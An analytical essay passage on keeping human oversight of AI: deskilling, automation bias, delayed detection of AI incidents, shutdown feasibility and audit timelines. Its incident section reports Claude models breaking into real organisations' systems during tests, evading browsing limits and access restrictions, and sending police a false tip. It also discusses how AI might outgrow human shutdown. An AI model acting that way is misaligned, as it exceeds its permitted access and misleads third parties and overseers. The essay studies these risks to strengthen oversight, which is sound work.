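The clearest warning that experienced people could lose skills by using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious spots. It compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, in 28.4%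 of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was not a randomised experiment, so something other than the use of AI may explain the result. The patients examined without AI in the second period may have differed from those in the first, and the centres were also performing more colonoscopies, which could have left doctors tired or hurried. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, so the doctors may instead have become less attentive when the highlights were missing, which would be easier to reverse.

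In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the most experienced rated 46% correctly and the least experienced only 20%. Since even the experts did badly when the suggestion was wrong, human approval of an AI's decision is less reassuring.

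The evidence from airline pilots is more mixed. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. Most could still control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of their position without a map display. If this holds elsewhere, people who rely on AI may keep their physical skills longer than the mental ones they need to oversee it.

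Airlines try to counter this by making pilots regularly practise emergencies in simulators. Catalini and colleagues recommend similar practice for other professions and think AI could make it cheap and realistic. But they point out that AI can also learn any task that a simulator reproduces perfectly. Simulator practice may therefore keep people able to judge known problems without preparing them for new ones.

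The paper's formulas give different answers about whether lost experience would make checking more expensive. One holds pay constant, so each check costs more because less experienced people take longer. In the other, experts' pay rises faster than their speed, so checks by less experienced people cost less. In practice, the bigger danger may be that a cheap check misses the mistake, and neither formula includes how often that happens.

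### How long problems went unnoticed

Anthropic took months to notice some problems in its AI tests, even though AI companies keep detailed transcripts of such tests, which should make problems easier to find there than almost anywhere else. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had got into another company's systems during testing, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models were supposed to attack a simulated target, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them connected to the internet.

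That search missed some of the runs. Anthropic found them in August, while gathering transcripts for the evaluation group METR, and discovered a fourth break-in from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. An automated scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

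People could not have done this search alone. At one minute per transcript, one person would need about 77 working years to read the 9.2 million transcripts and about 4,000 to read all 481 million. The search is good evidence that AI can find known kinds of misbehaviour in a large set of records. It is weaker evidence that AI can find unfamiliar kinds, because the four incidents it found again were already known. Another limitation is that the reviewer was a Claude model checking other Claude models.

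A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported milder problems from tests and from the company's own everyday use of Claude. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Fortune reported that in one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

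None of this shows Claude trying to escape human control. In the break-ins, Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation and had removed the safeguards in its public products, as testers normally do. But the delays show how long a mistake can last if nobody looks for it, even when records exist. Ordinary firms that use AI keep fewer records and have fewer people who could interpret them.

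### The people at the switch

Until AI became self-sufficient, people would still run the power stations, chip factories and data centres it needs. They could cut the power to a data centre, refuse to replace its broken parts or stop making new chips, all without understanding what the AI is thinking. This control may not last long. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that AI better than the top human experts at every remote task will probably arrive in the early 2030s. Such AI might then need human labour for only a year or two before it had enough machines to supply itself.

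The workers would first have to learn that something was wrong. A technician can see that a server is hot but not that the AI running on it is planning a fraud. The warning would usually have to come from someone who monitors the AI digitally, so people could still be able to shut the AI down but not know when to do it.

They would then have to agree, because a single technician who shut down a data centre without permission would probably be fired, and another would turn it back on. Closing one building would not stop an AI with copies in other buildings, perhaps in countries whose governments saw nothing wrong. Cutting off the public grid would affect everyone else before it stopped a data centre, because most data centres have batteries and diesel generators. When much of Texas lost power during a winter storm in February 2021, the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm and its effects.

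Shutting down AI would also cause a larger loss of output as people relied on it more. In the earlier wage example, AI that supplied 100 times as much digital work raised output 1.9-fold if the elasticity of substitution was 0.5, and 31-fold if it was 10. Switching that AI off would cut output by 47% in the first case and 97% in the second, even if everyone could go straight back to their old job. If nobody could still do the digital work, output would fall to zero in the formula with an elasticity of 0.5. Keeping accountants and programmers in practice would therefore help keep a shutdown feasible.

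Even a brief software failure can cause widespread disruption. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. To shut down a suspicious but useful AI, a government would have to accept a larger disruption, possibly on uncertain evidence. It might wait for better evidence, but the disruption from a shutdown would keep growing in the meantime.

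Better preparation could make the choice less drastic. Operators could separate systems so that stopping one AI wouldn't stop hospitals or payments, and rehearse running essential services without it. They could also decide in advance what would trigger a shutdown. American stock exchanges already have a rule like this for trading. For most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index triggers a 15-minute halt, so nobody has to argue for one during a panic.

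### What someone following instructions can judge

If AI directed people's physical work through cameras and earpieces, millions of people would have a chance to refuse a harmful instruction. They could best judge the work in front of them. An electrician would know that a cable was live or that a proposed connection would overheat, even if the AI said otherwise. An untrained worker who relied on the AI for each step might not. Giving novices an AI guide could therefore increase the number of people doing skilled work while reducing the number able to spot a dangerous instruction.

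A worker directed by an AI could not easily judge what the work was for. Wiring a data centre is much the same job whether the centre will run hospital records or a propaganda campaign. During the Second World War, young women at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, spent months adjusting dials on machines that separated uranium. Most learned that they had been helping to make an atomic bomb only after it had destroyed Hiroshima. Their managers told each worker only what the job required, and an AI could do the same without a large office of managers who knew the whole plan.

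Workers could learn more by comparing notes. People who separately ordered chemicals, altered the ventilation and removed the safety alarms might recognise a danger that none of them had noticed alone. They would need a way to contact each other that the AI did not control, and protection for anyone who stopped work to ask questions. Unions and inspectors could provide both. Because an AI might give a convincing false explanation, workers would also need someone else to ask.

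### Can audit laws arrive in time?

Catalini and colleagues argue that companies will check AI's work too little unless they have to pay for the harm they cause. A company bears the full cost of a careful check, while much of the benefit goes to others. Stricter liability and compulsory insurance would make companies willing to spend more on checking, and tamper-evident logs would make the checks cheaper. Liability works best when someone can trace the harm and the company can afford to pay for it, so it would do little about a disaster whose damage exceeds the company's assets.

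Some governments have begun to require outside checks. Illinois passed the first American state law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The governor signed it in July 2026, and the audits start in 2028. If robots could match American physical labour in late 2031, as in the fast production scenario, auditors would have time for about four annual rounds before then. If Cotra is right that AI might need human labour for only a year or two after it surpasses human experts, auditors might complete only one or two rounds in that period. If the build-out lasted until 2036 or later, they would have much more time to learn what to look for.

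Earlier laws suggest that a delay of two or more years before new rules apply is normal. Enron, an American energy company that had hidden its debts, went bankrupt in December 2001. Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act the following July, but large companies did not need an outside audit of their financial controls until financial years ending in late 2004. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and most of its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of them, some until December 2027.

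AI can change a great deal between annual audits. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, so an auditor's report could describe a model that the company had already replaced. Deadlines for reporting incidents are shorter, but they don't make anyone notice an incident sooner. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, but Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January break-in.

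Permanent inspectors could respond faster. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at every nuclear power plant, where they can walk around, watch the operators and ask questions on any day. Inspectors at a data centre could count the chips, measure their electricity use and check that the emergency switches work, all without relying on an AI's reports. To find out what the chips were computing, they would still need software they trusted and enough expertise to understand its results.
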